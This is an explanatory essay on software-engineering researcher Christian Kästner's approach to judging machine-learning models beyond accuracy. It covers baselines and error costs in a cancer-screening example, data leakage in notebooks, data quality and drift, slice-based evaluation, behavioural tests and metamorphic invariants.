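# Christian Kästner on judging machine-learning models beyond accuracy

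## Why one accuracy figure cannot show that a model is fit for use

Christian Kästner is a software-engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who studies how to build dependable products around machine-learning models. MIT Press published his textbook, *Machine Learning in Production*, in April 2025, and it is also free online. The book accompanies a university course that first ran in autumn 2019 with twelve graduate students. Kästner and his colleague Eunsuk Kang described that first run in *Teaching Software Engineering for AI-Enabled Systems* (2020). By spring 2026 he was teaching the course with Claire Le Goues, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Machine Learning in Production* course page (2026) lists large language models and AI agents among the topics.

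A machine-learning model is software whose rules are learned from examples instead of written by a programmer. To build one that detects cancer, a developer collects radiology scans with known diagnoses and splits them into training data and test data. A learning algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs largely match the diagnoses in the training data. The developer then runs the finished model on the test data, which the algorithm did not use. The share of outputs that match the diagnoses is the model's prediction accuracy. The split matters because a model that is flexible enough can memorise its training scans, and it would then score perfectly on those patients but be useless for anyone else.

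The developer usually splits the data at random, so both parts come from the same pool. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., because each example is drawn separately from the same distribution, meaning the same range of inputs with the same frequencies. An i.i.d. evaluation therefore measures how well a model does on more data of the kind it trained on. A hospital that installs the model needs it to do well on the target distribution, which is the range and frequency of inputs the model will receive in use. The two distributions may be the same, but the procedure doesn't check this.

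### What "correct" could mean for a model

Kästner's case against relying on the accuracy figure begins with ordinary software, such as a function that takes a date and returns the next one. Its author can write a specification, which states the intended behaviour precisely enough to tell whether an output is right. Here, the function must return the following day for any valid date in the Gregorian calendar. Verification means checking the program against that specification. If the function gets a single date wrong, it has a bug. Nobody would call it 99.99% accurate and consider that good enough, although a team may decide that the bug is too expensive to fix. Validation means checking that the program meets the user's needs. If a customer needed the Hebrew calendar, the function could pass verification and still be useless to them.

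No one can write an equivalent specification for a cancer detector. "Report whether the scan shows cancer" is a goal, and the labelled scans are examples of meeting it, but neither provides a rule for determining the right output for a new scan. If anyone had such a rule, a programmer could implement it without machine learning. Kästner and Kang describe the move to machine learning as a shift from deductive reasoning, which derives conclusions from stated rules, to inductive reasoning, which infers rules from observed cases and cannot guarantee that even a strong pattern will hold in the next case. Engineers at Google had met the same difficulty in practice. In *The ML Test Score* (2017), Breck, Cai and colleagues drew up 28 tests and monitoring needs from their experience with production systems, and noted that a model's prediction behaviour is hard to specify in advance.

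A single wrong output no longer counts as a defect, because there is no statement of what the answer should be. Randomness has little to do with this, since a trained classifier normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same scan.

That leaves validation, where Kästner borrows the statistician George Box's line that all models are wrong but some are useful. He considers a model fit if its predictions, mistakes included, are good enough for a particular use. He therefore advises against the term "model bug" and against calling models correct, because both expressions imply that any wrong output is a fault to repair.

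The contrast between ordinary programs and models is slightly overstated. Many ordinary programs lack a complete specification, as Kästner and Kang concede, and engineers have long built reliable systems out of unreliable parts. A model's developers also often know some requirements before training, such as that the model should treat two groups of patients alike, and they can test for those. I think a narrower claim is sound, which is that no specification covers the model's main task, so no test of that task can give an unqualified pass.

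### Machine learning as requirements engineering

Requirements engineering is the work of figuring out what software to build. An analyst interviews users, finds that their wishes conflict, considers legal and safety constraints, and writes a specification that suits most of the users. Kästner holds that machine learning is more like this work than like coding. By summer 2020, Kästner had presented the idea in the lecture slides *Model Quality*, labeled "my pet theory", under the heading "Machine learning is requirements engineering", which is also the title of an essay linked there.

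In the comparison, the training data correspond to the interviews, and the learning algorithm condenses them into rules, as the analyst did. The learned model is the specification. Turning it into a running service corresponds to coding, which tools do almost automatically. If the model is the specification, the developer has nothing to verify it against and can only ask whether it is the right specification. An evaluator should therefore ask whether the training data were representative and sufficient, just as one would ask an analyst whether they had interviewed the nurses as well as the head of radiology.

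The comparison between models and written requirements is limited because people can read a requirement and object to it, but usually can't do the same with a model. The 2020 slides include a small learned model that is an exception, a list of rules that predicts arrest for, among others, anyone with more than three prior offences. A defendant's lawyer could dispute each rule. A neural network that processes scans consists of a great many numerical weights, which people can't read and dispute in this way. Requirements engineering depends on showing the document to the people it concerns, and that step is mostly lost with such a network. Kästner accepts that this makes a model harder to validate than a written requirement. He also warns in the slides that the analogy will probably confuse most people without a longer explanation.

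### One patient in 2,000

Counting matches is still the natural way to start judging fit, and Kästner's running example shows how badly it can mislead. The product is a screening tool that supports physicians, in a population where about 1 patient in 2,000 has cancer. Picture 200,000 patients, 100 of them ill, and a model that finds 90% of the ill and raises a false alarm for 5% of the healthy. (These two rates are an illustration, not measurements of a real system.)

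| | 100 ill patients | 199,900 healthy patients |
|---|---|---|
| Model raises an alarm | 90 | 9,995 |
| Model raises no alarm | 10 | 189,905 |

The model is right 189,995 times out of 200,000, an accuracy of about 95.0%. Its recall, the share of real cases it finds, is 90%. Its precision, the share of alarms that are right, is 90 out of 10,085, or about 0.9%. A physician who follows up every alarm will examine roughly 112 people for each cancer found.

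A program that always answered "no cancer" in the model's place would be right 199,900 times, an accuracy of 99.95%, but would find none of the patients with cancer. Its recall would be zero, and its precision would be undefined because it never predicts cancer. *Model Correctness and Accuracy*, the course's slide deck from spring 2025, gives the same example with 10,000 patients, 5 of whom have cancer, and adds a random guesser that is 50% accurate and happens to find 3 of the 5. Anyone who ranked the candidates by accuracy would choose the program that never detects cancer.

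Even a better detector may not beat the accuracy of a model that always predicts "no cancer". To do so, it must produce fewer false alarms than correct detections, which means a precision above 50%. That is a strange requirement for the first, cheap stage of screening for a rare disease.

### Baselines and the price of a mistake

Kästner's remedy starts with a baseline, the result that some simple alternative would achieve on the same data. Always giving the most common answer is one. Others are random guessing, repeating the last observed value (tomorrow's weather will resemble today's), and a rule of thumb such as reporting cancer when a scan has more than ten dark pixels with lighter ones around them. If a good model already exists, it belongs in the comparison too. He then measures progress over the baseline as a reduction in error:

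reduction in error = (model accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

Raising accuracy from 50% to 75% removes half of the mistakes. Raising it from 99.9% to 99.99% removes 90% of them, though the accuracy figure barely changes. A model with 99% accuracy makes a third fewer mistakes than a baseline with 98.5%, which may or may not be worth the effort.

A table of 164 predictions in the slides shows why an accuracy score has to be accompanied by a baseline. The model sorts patients into grade 5 cancer, grade 3 cancer and benign, and gets 116 right, or 70.7%. If the tester asks only whether each patient has grade 5 cancer, the same predictions are right 148 times, or 90.2%, which is only slightly above the 89.0% that answering "not grade 5" every time would score. Neither of the model's percentages shows that it classified 27 of the 70 cancers as benign.

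Comparing a model with a baseline is not enough to show that it is fit for use. The formula gives the screening model a score of about −99, because the model makes 10,005 mistakes where the constant answer makes 100. That score is correct but a bad guide to choosing between them, since the formula treats a missed cancer and a needless follow-up as equal. A false alarm brings the patient stress and further procedures, perhaps unnecessary treatment. A miss can leave the cancer to grow until treatment no longer works, and Kästner considers it much worse. Compared with the constant answer, the model avoids 90 misses and causes 9,995 false alarms, so it is better if a miss is more than about 111 times as bad as a false alarm. Physicians and patients can debate that ratio, but it cannot be calculated from a test set.

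Developers can often change the balance between precision and recall without retraining the model. Many classifiers output a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the product raises an alarm. A lower threshold detects more sick patients but also raises more false alarms, so recall rises and precision falls. Researchers often summarise a model's performance across all thresholds with one number, the area under a curve. Kästner finds this less useful in practice because a hospital has to choose a threshold, and the model with the larger area may perform worse in the only range of thresholds the hospital can accept.

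The accuracy a model needs varies greatly by task. According to Kästner, 99% may be exceptionally good for cancer prognosis but terrible for avoiding aircraft collisions, while 10% may be enough for drug discovery, where a chemist is willing to check many false leads. The accuracy needed also depends on the rest of the product. In their course slides, Kästner and Vasilescu (2025) teach students to design for wrong predictions. For example, the software can cap an output at a safe limit or switch to a backup model under conditions known to cause trouble, and a site that bans suspected spammers can offer an appeal. A model can therefore be fit for a product with these protections but not for one without them, even though its accuracy is the same.

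### What the average hides

Even when a team has chosen its measure well and has a sensible baseline, Kästner objects to judging a model by one number because of what goes into the average.

Average accuracy weights every test input equally, but users mind some mistakes more than others. A person may forgive a voice assistant for misunderstanding "Add asafetida to my shopping list" but not "Call mom". Frequency is also a poor guide to importance. Questions about the weather are very common, but shopping commands earn the company more money. In the cancer case, a form of the disease that needs rapid treatment matters more than its share of the test scans suggests.

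Mistakes also cluster in particular groups, and a small group has little effect on overall accuracy. If a model is right for only 50% of a group that makes up 2% of the test data, but for 95% of the other patients, its overall accuracy is still 94.1%. Kästner's 2020 slides cite a *New York Times* report from that March that speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft misidentified 35% of Black speakers' words and did much better with white speakers. He recommends separate results for deliberately chosen subsets of the test data, called slices.

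When a condition is rare, a test set can be too small to measure recall even before it is divided into subgroups. The same slides give 384 examples as the sample size needed to estimate a percentage to within five points at 95% confidence. If 1 patient in 2,000 is ill, about four in five test sets of that size would contain no ill patients, making recall impossible to compute. The slides also include a rule of thumb from Geoff Hulten, the author of *Building Intelligent Systems*, that thousands of examples are usually good and tens of thousands are probably overkill. At the same rate of illness, however, 10,000 screening patients would include only about five with cancer.

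A model can also score well by relying on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the collected data but may not hold in use. An i.i.d. evaluation doesn't reveal the problem, because the test data contain the same pattern.

Finally, the test data may not represent the data the model receives in use. A cancer model that does well on one hospital's scans may do much worse at another with different equipment and patients. A difference in the proportion of ill patients is enough to make the test result misleading. Developers who find too few ill patients may well build a test set with equal numbers of ill and healthy ones. On that set, the model from the table above would have a precision of about 95%. In the clinic, its precision would be 0.9%, even with the same recall and false-alarm rate.

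Accuracy is even harder to measure for large language models. Developers train them on so much text that, as Kästner observes, it is hard to imagine what would lie outside the training distribution or to define a target distribution at all. Many of their tasks also have no single expected answer. Two good summaries of the same email thread may share few words, so a tester must decide what makes a summary satisfactory before scoring the model.

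Kästner still calls assuring model quality "an essential building block" of any strategy for a product that contains a model. Testing on stored scans exposes no patient to a bad prediction, and it can stop a poor model before it reaches a clinic. For the cancer tool, he would also want a clinical trial in which physicians use the whole system, and monitoring after release.

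## Checking the data behind the score

Models often do worse in use, or in someone else's evaluation, than their developers reported. Kästner attributes most inflated scores to honest mistakes, although a contractor or a competition entrant could inflate a score on purpose in the same ways. Apart from a badly chosen measure, the causes are problems with the data. The test data may differ from the data the model will receive in use, may have influenced the training, or may contain the same errors as the training data.

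### A pattern in random numbers

Data leakage occurs when information that should stay in the test data reaches training. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022), which Kästner co-wrote, demonstrates it with a short program that reports a pattern where none exists.

1. The program creates 200 samples. Each has 10,000 features (input values, such as a patient's age or weight), all of them random numbers, and one of two labels, also chosen at random.
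2. It ranks the features by how closely each one tracks the labels across all 200 samples, and keeps the best 25.
3. It splits the samples at random. With the library's default setting, 150 go to training and 50 to testing.
4. It trains a classifier on the 150 and evaluates it on the 50. The reported accuracy is 0.76, or 38 right out of 50.

The labels are coin flips, so the expected accuracy is 0.5. Random guessing would get 38 or more right only about once in 6,500 tries, so the small test set doesn't explain the higher accuracy.

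The fault is in step 2. Among 10,000 random columns, some will correlate with the 200 labels by chance, and the best 25 will have correlations of roughly 0.2 or more, positive or negative. The program picked those 25 using the labels of all 200 samples, including the 50 it later tested on. The chance correlations therefore appear in the test data too, and they inflate the classifier's test score.

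To fix this, the developer splits the data first, then chooses the 25 features using only the 150 training samples and keeps the same columns for the test samples. The chosen features will still match the training labels by chance, but they have no connection with the test labels, so accuracy should fall back to about 0.5.

### How test data get into training

Choosing features is one kind of preprocessing, the work of preparing data before training. Other kinds, such as rescaling every value by the largest and smallest in the whole dataset, cause the same problem if done before the split. The effect of rescaling is usually much smaller than in the random example, because training and test data tend to have similar ranges.

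Sometimes the training and test sets overlap. A developer might type the wrong variable name and test on the training data, or save a random split to two files, then later repeat the split and replace only the training file. Overlap can also come from a reasonable attempt to deal with rare diseases. A developer with few cancer scans might duplicate them before splitting the data, so that copies of the same scan end up in both sets. Here too, the developer should split first, then duplicate only the training scans.

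Reusing a test set is harder to avoid. Developers normally set aside a third portion, the validation data, for comparing versions of a model, and save the test data for a final evaluation. If a disappointing final score prompts a developer to improve the model and test it again on the same data, the second result is no longer independent. One repeat does little harm, but a team that tests after every change will gradually fit its model to the test set. Research communities do the same when they publish the best models on a shared benchmark and start the next round from them. The course slides *Model Correctness and Accuracy* recommend fresh test data at regular intervals and point to statistical methods for estimating how much a team needs. Kästner accepts that using every test set only once may cost too much.

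To find out how common these mistakes are, Yang and colleagues wrote a static analysis, a program that inspects code without running it. They applied it to notebooks, documents that combine code and results, where data scientists do much of their work. The tool follows each dataset from the line that loads it to the library calls that train or evaluate a model. It treats operations on one row at a time, such as filling a gap with a fixed value, as harmless. Operations that combine rows, such as computing a mean, can carry information from test rows into training, and operations that duplicate rows can put copies on both sides of a split. The tool gives a warning when it finds either risk, or when training and test data share rows. Validation code looks the same as testing code, so the tool counts any data used more than once to evaluate models as validation data. If a notebook has no other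 evaluation data, the tool reports that it lacks an independent test.

The researchers first compared the tool with their own reading of 100 randomly chosen notebooks. It ran on 94 of them, and 40 of its 41 warnings were right, a precision of 97.6%. It missed 19 of the 59 leaks, for a recall of 67.8%. The researchers also report an accuracy of 92.9%, but a program that never gave a warning would have scored 79%. Finding leaks by eye was hard too, and the researchers had to correct their first labels for seven notebooks.

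They then ran the tool on 108,273 notebooks, nearly all from the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers had collected every GitHub notebook in repositories created in September 2021 and kept those that used a supported machine-learning library. The tool reported at least one leak in 29.6% of the GitHub notebooks: 18.5% had no independent test, 12.3% leaked through preprocessing and 6.5% had overlapping data. The rate was highest in student assignments, at 33.0%, but even tutorials had a rate of 16.2%. In notebooks from two competitions on the site Kaggle, the rate for preprocessing leaks alone was above 55%. The organisers of those competitions hand out the test inputs without the labels, and entrants often merge them with the training data before preprocessing both.

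These figures show how often rules were broken, but it is much less clear how many scores were badly wrong. When the researchers experimented with some of the notebooks, the leaks often made little or no difference to accuracy. The researchers could not repeat this on a large sample because public notebooks are hard to rerun. However, they had also heard of research teams at large technology companies that accidentally tested on training data and got entirely misleading results. The warnings about missing independent tests are the least certain, since a developer may keep the final test data outside the notebook. The tool also can't detect when someone has edited and rerun the same cell twenty times.

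Machine-learning libraries offer "pipelines" that learn the preprocessing from the training data alone, but only 5.5% of the GitHub notebooks used them, and 18.1% of those still leaked through preprocessing. *An Abstract Interpretation-Based Data Leakage Static Analysis* describes a tool with the stricter aim of proving that a notebook has no leakage, and reports a test on 2,111 Kaggle notebooks. Kästner says practitioners rarely use such tools, so he advises them to review the code that splits and prepares the data.

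A firmer safeguard is to keep the test data away from the people who build the model. A hospital that commissions a cancer detector could hold back some scans and test the finished model on them itself. The hospital would need someone who understands the data well enough to split them, and repeatedly reporting scores to the developers would bring back the problem of reusing test data. If the developers collected the scans, the hospital may not be able to afford an independent set.

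### When a random split is the wrong split

A developer can follow all these rules and still get an inflated score, because a random split works only if the data points are independent. If each patient has several scans, a random split puts some of a patient's scans in training and others in testing, and the model may learn to recognise the patient and reproduce the diagnosis from training. Assigning all of each patient's scans to either training or testing prevents this.

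When data are collected over time, the developer should pick a date, train the model on data from before it and test on data from after it. Tuesday's share price is much easier to predict if Monday's and Wednesday's are both in the training data, but nobody has Wednesday's price when they need the prediction. Splitting by company instead doesn't solve the problem, as *Model Correctness and Accuracy* points out, because later prices from the companies in the training data still reveal where the economy was heading.

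Sometimes the dataset doesn't record the connection. The slides mention a competition to detect distracted drivers from photographs, where several pictures may show the same driver with no column identifying the driver. Yang and colleagues didn't design their tool to detect this kind of leak because finding it requires knowing what the data mean. Kästner advises the team to discuss possible dependencies explicitly.

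Splitting by patient and by date still won't make one hospital's scans representative of another's. The developer also needs test data from the places where the model will run, either as a separate set for each site or as one broad collection. This may be impossible early in a project, when nobody yet knows who will use the product. Once the product is running, representative inputs arrive every day, but without labels, which have to be collected separately.

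### Shortcuts and the scanner number

Kästner uses an urban legend to explain label leakage, in which an unintended cue in the input gives away the answer. In the story, an early military project trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs. The network did very well on held-out pictures but failed in the field, because the photographs with tanks had been taken on sunny days and the others on cloudy ones, and it had learned to detect the weather.

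His medical example is less clear-cut. Scans usually carry the ID number of the machine that made them, and some models learned to use it to tell mobile scanners from stationary ones. Scans from mobile machines are much more likely to show cancer, because staff take those machines to patients too ill to be moved. The number therefore predicts cancer, even though it has nothing to do with what a tumour looks like.

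Kästner thinks a model may be right to use such a correlation if the number will also be available in use and the product isn't supposed to replace the human judgement behind the choice of scanner. A physician decided that this patient was too ill to move, which is real information about the patient. The tank network's correlation, by contrast, was an accident of how someone collected the pictures, so it wouldn't hold in the field.

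The rule is sensible, but to apply it a developer needs to know what the product is for and when each piece of information becomes available, as well as what is in the dataset. Even a permitted correlation can stop holding. If the hospital starts using mobile scanners for routine screening, the number will no longer mean what it did. The correlation may also be of little use to a physician who already knows that the patient is very ill. Kästner advises developers to distrust scores that look too good and to use explainability techniques, which estimate how much each input contributes to a prediction. Tests of specific behaviours can also expose shortcuts.

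### Checking the records themselves

Splitting the data correctly doesn't help if the training and test data contain the same mistake. Breck and colleagues warn that a bug in a feature may be almost impossible to detect once it is in both. To explain how to look for bad data, Kästner uses the example of a supermarket whose software predicts how much stock to order.

Collecting more data reduces the effect of random errors but not of systematic ones. Suppose a shop weighs its bananas on a scale that is off by about 5 kg each time, sometimes high and sometimes low. The average of 100 weighings will be off by only about 0.5 kg, and the average of 10,000 by about 0.05 kg. If the scale always reads 5 kg low, the average will be 5 kg low no matter how many weighings there are. A model trained on those records will order too few bananas, and testing it on more records from the same scale won't reveal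 the error. In the course slides *Data Quality*, Wu and Kästner (2024) recommend averaging to deal with noise and calibrating to deal with bias. Kästner also traces most fairness problems in machine learning to systematic error. A model that learns from past court decisions biased against a minority will repeat the bias, and adding more decisions from the same courts won't remove it.

Before automating any checks, the team should explore the data. They should plot the range of prices and quantities, look for relationships between columns, and ask people in the business about anything odd, such as one region selling four times the usual amount of toilet paper last June. Developers learn what normal data look like this way, but an error that has always been there will also look normal to them.

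The next step is a schema, a set of strict rules about the format of the data. Every product needs a unique ID, a quantity must be a positive number, and the unit must be "count", "kg" or "liter". Software can then reject an order form that reads "12.p kg". Developers often dislike writing schemas, so some tools infer one from sample data. Breck and colleagues suggest starting from statistics of the training data and adjusting them with domain knowledge, or writing down expectations before looking at the data, so that the data don't bias them. Wu and Kästner call a schema a "very low bar". An entry of 120 kg passes even if the delivery was 12 kg.

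Anomaly detection flags values that are well-formed but implausible. If the shop rarely sells more than 2,000 kg of bananas a week, a recorded shipment of 80,000 kg should be checked. A mistaken entry of 1,800 kg won't be flagged because it looks normal. Anomaly detection can also flag correct data, since a snowstorm or a big discount produces real sales that look wrong. If a cleaning script deletes all outliers, the model can't learn from the weeks when good predictions matter most.

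Cross-checking can catch some mistakes that look plausible. The weight on a delivery receipt should match the weight on the shop's scale, and the shop can't sell more bananas than it bought. A mismatch shows that something is wrong but not which record to correct, and cross-checking misses an error that both sources share.

Researchers have also built data linters, which search for suspicious values such as 999 or 1 January 1970 that may stand for missing data. Their warnings are only hints, since 999 may be a real quantity, and Kästner knows of no linter in wide use. Even basic checks are far from universal. Breck and colleagues surveyed several dozen teams at Google and found that none of their 28 tests was used by more than 80% of the teams, although for most of the tests at least half of the teams had done some of the work.

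### Three kinds of drift

Data can stop being right after the team collects them. Kästner distinguishes three kinds of drift, which all tend to lower model accuracy but need different fixes.

| | Cause | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data drift | The inputs change. A local farmer's heirloom cucumbers look unlike any in the training photographs. | Inputs move away from the training data, and the model's average confidence falls. | Add examples of the new inputs. The old labels still hold. |
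| Concept drift | The right answer for the same input changes. A fad diet raises demand for cucumbers in winter. | Accuracy falls although the inputs look the same. | Relabel or replace the outdated examples, then retrain. |
| Schema drift | The format or meaning of the data changes. A software update makes the tills record kilograms instead of pounds. | Values change abruptly. Reported sales drop by about half. | Fix the code that produces or reads the data, then retrain if bad data reached training. |

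Comparing this month's inputs with the training data can reveal data drift but not concept drift, in which the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same. To detect concept drift, the team needs to know how often recent predictions were wrong. A later version of *Data Quality* (Kästner and Vasilescu, 2025) suggests another check. If people label the old training examples again, different labels indicate concept drift and unchanged labels indicate data drift. People can relabel photographs of vegetables, but not the data for a sales forecast, where the label is what customers bought and the team has to wait for new sales.

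A schema check will catch some schema drift, such as a missing column, but not a switch from pounds to kilograms, because the numbers are still valid. Automatic retraining could make things worse, since the new training data would mix the two units. Kästner says the hard part of monitoring in practice is deciding how large or sudden a change must be before the software alerts a person.

A team can prepare for some changes. If it expects the checkout cameras to get worse with age, it can add blurred copies of the photographs to the training data. It can also photograph heirloom vegetables before the shop sells them, or give the forecasting model an input for whether a fad diet is under way.

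### Better data at the source

Kästner argues that a team usually gains more by improving how it collects data than by cleaning the data afterwards. Students and competition entrants receive a fixed dataset, but developers of a real product can often redesign the form a nurse fills in, rewrite the instructions for the people who label scans, or pay for several labels per scan. They can also ask the supermarket's employees which deliveries tend to go unrecorded. Those employees often enter data on top of their normal jobs, for no extra pay. Kästner warns against responding to poor records with more surveillance when the system's design gives people little reason to record carefully.

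He cites a finding that 65% of teams had some control over data collection and curation. He attributes it to one big technology company, but it comes from *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), for which Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues surveyed 267 practitioners recruited through contacts at more than 40 companies and through online forums. They also interviewed 35 people, most of whom said their teams saw data collection, rather than model development, as the most important place to intervene. However, people who answer a survey on fairness may care more about data than most developers do.

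Kästner's other main source describes what happens when teams neglect this work. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who were building AI for uses such as cancer detection and landslide warnings. Of them, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", a problem in the data that caused further trouble later in the project. Some teams had trained models to detect eye disease on spotless images, and the models failed in use when the images had small specks of dust. In another case from the study, which Kästner and Vasilescu repeat, a medical robotics project lost four months of data after collaborators changed a schema without understanding the context.

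Sambasivan and colleagues judged that such cascades are largely avoidable through deliberate practices. Documentation is one such practice. Kästner and Vasilescu praise data cards, which are structured summaries of how a dataset came about, but say they take so much work that teams usually ignore them.

Both studies rely on what practitioners reported, and neither compared teams that improved their data collection with teams that spent the same effort on cleaning. They show that many teams could act earlier and that acting late has serious consequences. The argument for putting collection first depends more on the difference between noise and systematic error. If nobody knows that the banana scale reads 5 kg low, no cleaning script will correct its readings.

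## Testing groups of inputs and specific behaviours

Average accuracy can hide poor performance on a small group of inputs, even when the test data are clean and representative. Suppose a hospital tests its cancer detector on 10,000 scans, 300 of which come from children. The model is right on 60% of the children's scans and 96% of the rest, so its overall accuracy is 94.9%. If it got every child's scan wrong, its overall accuracy would still be 93.1%.

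Besides reporting accuracy by slice, Kästner recommends behavioural tests, which check one expected behaviour at a time with data made or chosen for it.

### Choosing slices

Kästner would choose slices based on what the product needs, whereas teams often report accuracy by whatever columns the dataset has, such as age and sex in the hospital's records. A rare cancer that requires fast treatment should have its own slice, and so should any group the product might treat unfairly. To learn whether the model can distinguish a tumour from a lymph node in the armpit, the team needs scans on which that distinction matters. Teams can also use complaints to find slices. If a few physicians report missed cancers in young children, the team can check whether those reports reflect a wider pattern.

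Testers of ordinary software also divide inputs into groups. For the next-date function, they would try months of different lengths and both leap and non-leap years. One date from each group may be enough, but a slice needs many cases because the tester is estimating how often the model is wrong.

Small slices give unreliable results. If a model is right on 24 of 30 cases, its measured accuracy is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 points (1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) ≈ 0.14). For the 300 children's scans the margin is under 6 points, so chance can't explain the gap between 60% and 96%. Checking many slices also produces false alarms, since at the usual 5% significance level about one in twenty slices with no real problem will look unusual by chance. Kästner points to tools such as SliceFinder, which search many slices and apply statistical tests. He advises collecting more test data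 for important slices that are too small.

Teams usually fix a weak slice by adding more training data of that kind. At Apple, developers using the Overton system write code that picks out, for example, questions about nutrition, then improve the model on those questions, typically by adding labelled examples. If more data doesn't help, the team can instead change the product so that it asks users to confirm predictions for that slice before acting on them, or refuses such inputs.

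### Slicing by meaning

Slicing by age is easy if the dataset records age, but slicing texts by topic is much harder. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), Yang, Hong and colleagues examined the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site for sharing evaluation results. Nearly all of the 17 kinds of slice they found relied on existing labels or a few lines of code. Slices by text length appeared 61 times, while slices by topic, the only kind that needed a machine-learning model, appeared three times.

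Keyword searches are a poor way to find the inputs that belong to a group. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for "location" found only 5.9% of the reviews about location. The researchers then read 30% of the relevant reviews and wrote a longer search pattern, but it still found only 65% of the reviews about location.

Their tool, SemSlicer, uses language models instead. The user types a phrase such as "Muslim", and the tool turns it into a yes-or-no question about each text. A strong model (GPT-4 in the experiments) answers the question for eight sample texts. A smaller, cheaper model then uses those answers as examples to label the whole dataset. Slicing 6,000 online comments this way cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for human labellers.

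The researchers tested SemSlicer on 26 slices whose correct contents they already knew. The best automatic version had an average F1 score of 71.6%. (F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low.) When a person helped write the question, the score rose to 75.9%. Models did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 slices, and SemSlicer's imperfect versions of the slices still revealed all seven, with one false alarm.

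In the false alarm, a hate-speech classifier was right on only 63.8% of the texts SemSlicer had selected, but on 70.6% of the texts about gay people, slightly above its overall accuracy of 69.4%. The apparent weakness came from how SemSlicer selected the texts, so a developer should read a sample of any weak slice before paying for more training data.

Slicing can also show testers that they asked for the wrong texts. Yang and colleagues gave the tool to one researcher who wanted a slice about gender. Many of the selected texts merely contained words like "he" or "she", and the researcher realised that they wanted texts about imbalances of power instead.

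### Testing one behaviour at a time

A sentiment classifier labels reviews as positive or negative. Its accuracy on reviews containing "not" is weak evidence of whether it handles negation, because other words in a review are often enough to predict the label. "The service isn't lousy" is a better test, because a model that just counts unpleasant words will get it wrong.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2020), by Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, popularised this kind of testing. It introduced CheckList, a method for testing language models and the products that use them. Kästner takes most of his examples from the paper. For example, a sentiment classifier should cope with typos and ignore web addresses. It should also give the writer's opinion more weight than other people's, and recognise that someone who used to hate an airline may now like it. Kästner sees such tests as a form of unit testing, in which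 programmers check one small part of a program at a time, and he titled his 2021 essay on them *Rediscovering Unit Testing*.

Ideally, the behaviours to test come from the product's requirements, but nobody can list everything a model must learn. Knowledge of the field can suggest more. A linguist would think of testing negation, and watching radiologists at work might reveal what they look for in a difficult scan. In practice, teams often read a sample of wrong predictions, guess at a common cause and write a test to check the guess.

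The tester then needs data, and there are four common ways to get them:

| Source of data | Example for negation | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Templates or other generators | Fill the gaps in "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]" to get "I don't love the seats". | The sentences may be repetitive or unnatural. |
| New collection | Pay people to write reviews that use negation. | It takes time and money. |
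| Transformation | Rewrite a positive review with a double negative and keep its label. | The rewrite may change the meaning, making the label wrong. |
| Slicing | Select existing reviews that contain "not" or "never". | Other words may reveal the answer. |

A template that combines five negations, ten verbs and twenty nouns gives 1,000 sentences with known labels. However, those sentences are so alike that a high score shows only that the model handles this pattern. A language model can write more varied examples, such as sarcastic reviews of a watch, but someone should check that they are sarcastic.

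A behavioural test produces a failure rate, and the team has to decide what rate it can accept. Training on data of the same kind, with examples that differ only in the behaviour of interest, can stop a model from relying on a shortcut. The team then needs different examples for testing, as with any other test data.

### Whether behavioural tests predict accuracy elsewhere

Kästner hypothesises that a model with the right behaviours will generalise better to data unlike its training data. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this idea in *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*.

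1. They trained 100 sentiment classifiers from the same language model, BERT, on Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Only the random seed differed. The classifiers had similar accuracy on other reviews of such products, but their accuracy varied on ten other kinds of review, such as reviews of films and television.
2. They made eight behavioural tests by selecting kitchen reviews that contained certain keywords, such as "not", "better" or "would have".
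3. For each of the ten target domains, they fitted a linear model that predicted the classifiers' accuracy there from their accuracy on kitchen reviews. They then added the eight test results and checked whether the predictions improved.

The tests significantly improved the predictions in five of the ten domains. Results on random slices of the reviews didn't improve them similarly, so the benefit didn't come just from adding more numbers. The tests tended to help more in domains that differed more from kitchen products.

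This is encouraging but modest evidence. The researchers admit that keywords were a crude choice and that they used them because better methods took much more work. The words "not" and "n't" appeared in 51.6% of the reviews, so that slice was too similar to the whole dataset to be very informative. "Would have" and similar phrases appeared in only 3.6% and were more useful. Some tests largely duplicated others, and doing better on a test was sometimes associated with doing worse in a new domain. The experiment also found only a correlation among models that differed by chance, so it did not show that teaching a model to handle negation would make it more accurate on film reviews.

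### Invariants

Labels are often the most expensive part of a test, and some properties can be checked without them. An invariant is a property that the predictions should satisfy whatever the right answers are. The most useful ones for models compare the predictions for two related inputs, and Kästner writes them in the form

h(f(x)) = f(g(x))

where f is the model, x is an input, g changes the input, and h describes how the prediction should change in response. Software engineers call this a metamorphic relation.

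Suppose a team decides that its cancer detector should ignore the scanner number in the corner of each image. Here g crops out the corner and h leaves the prediction unchanged, so the model should give the same answer with and without the number. The team can test this without knowing whether the patient has cancer.

For negation, g replaces "is" with "is not" and h(y) = 1 − y, where y is the model's score from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). If "The food is good" scores 0.9, then "The food is not good" should score 0.1. But "The food is not terrible" is only faint praise, so a good model might score "The food is terrible" at 0.05 and its negation at 0.6 rather than 0.95. A tester would do better to check that the two scores fall on opposite sides of 0.5, though even a good model will sometimes fail that check.

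The next-date function has a bug if it returns a day that is neither 1 nor one more than the day before. Most invariants for models are only expectations about what usually holds, so Kästner counts how often a model violates them, much as one would count wrong predictions.

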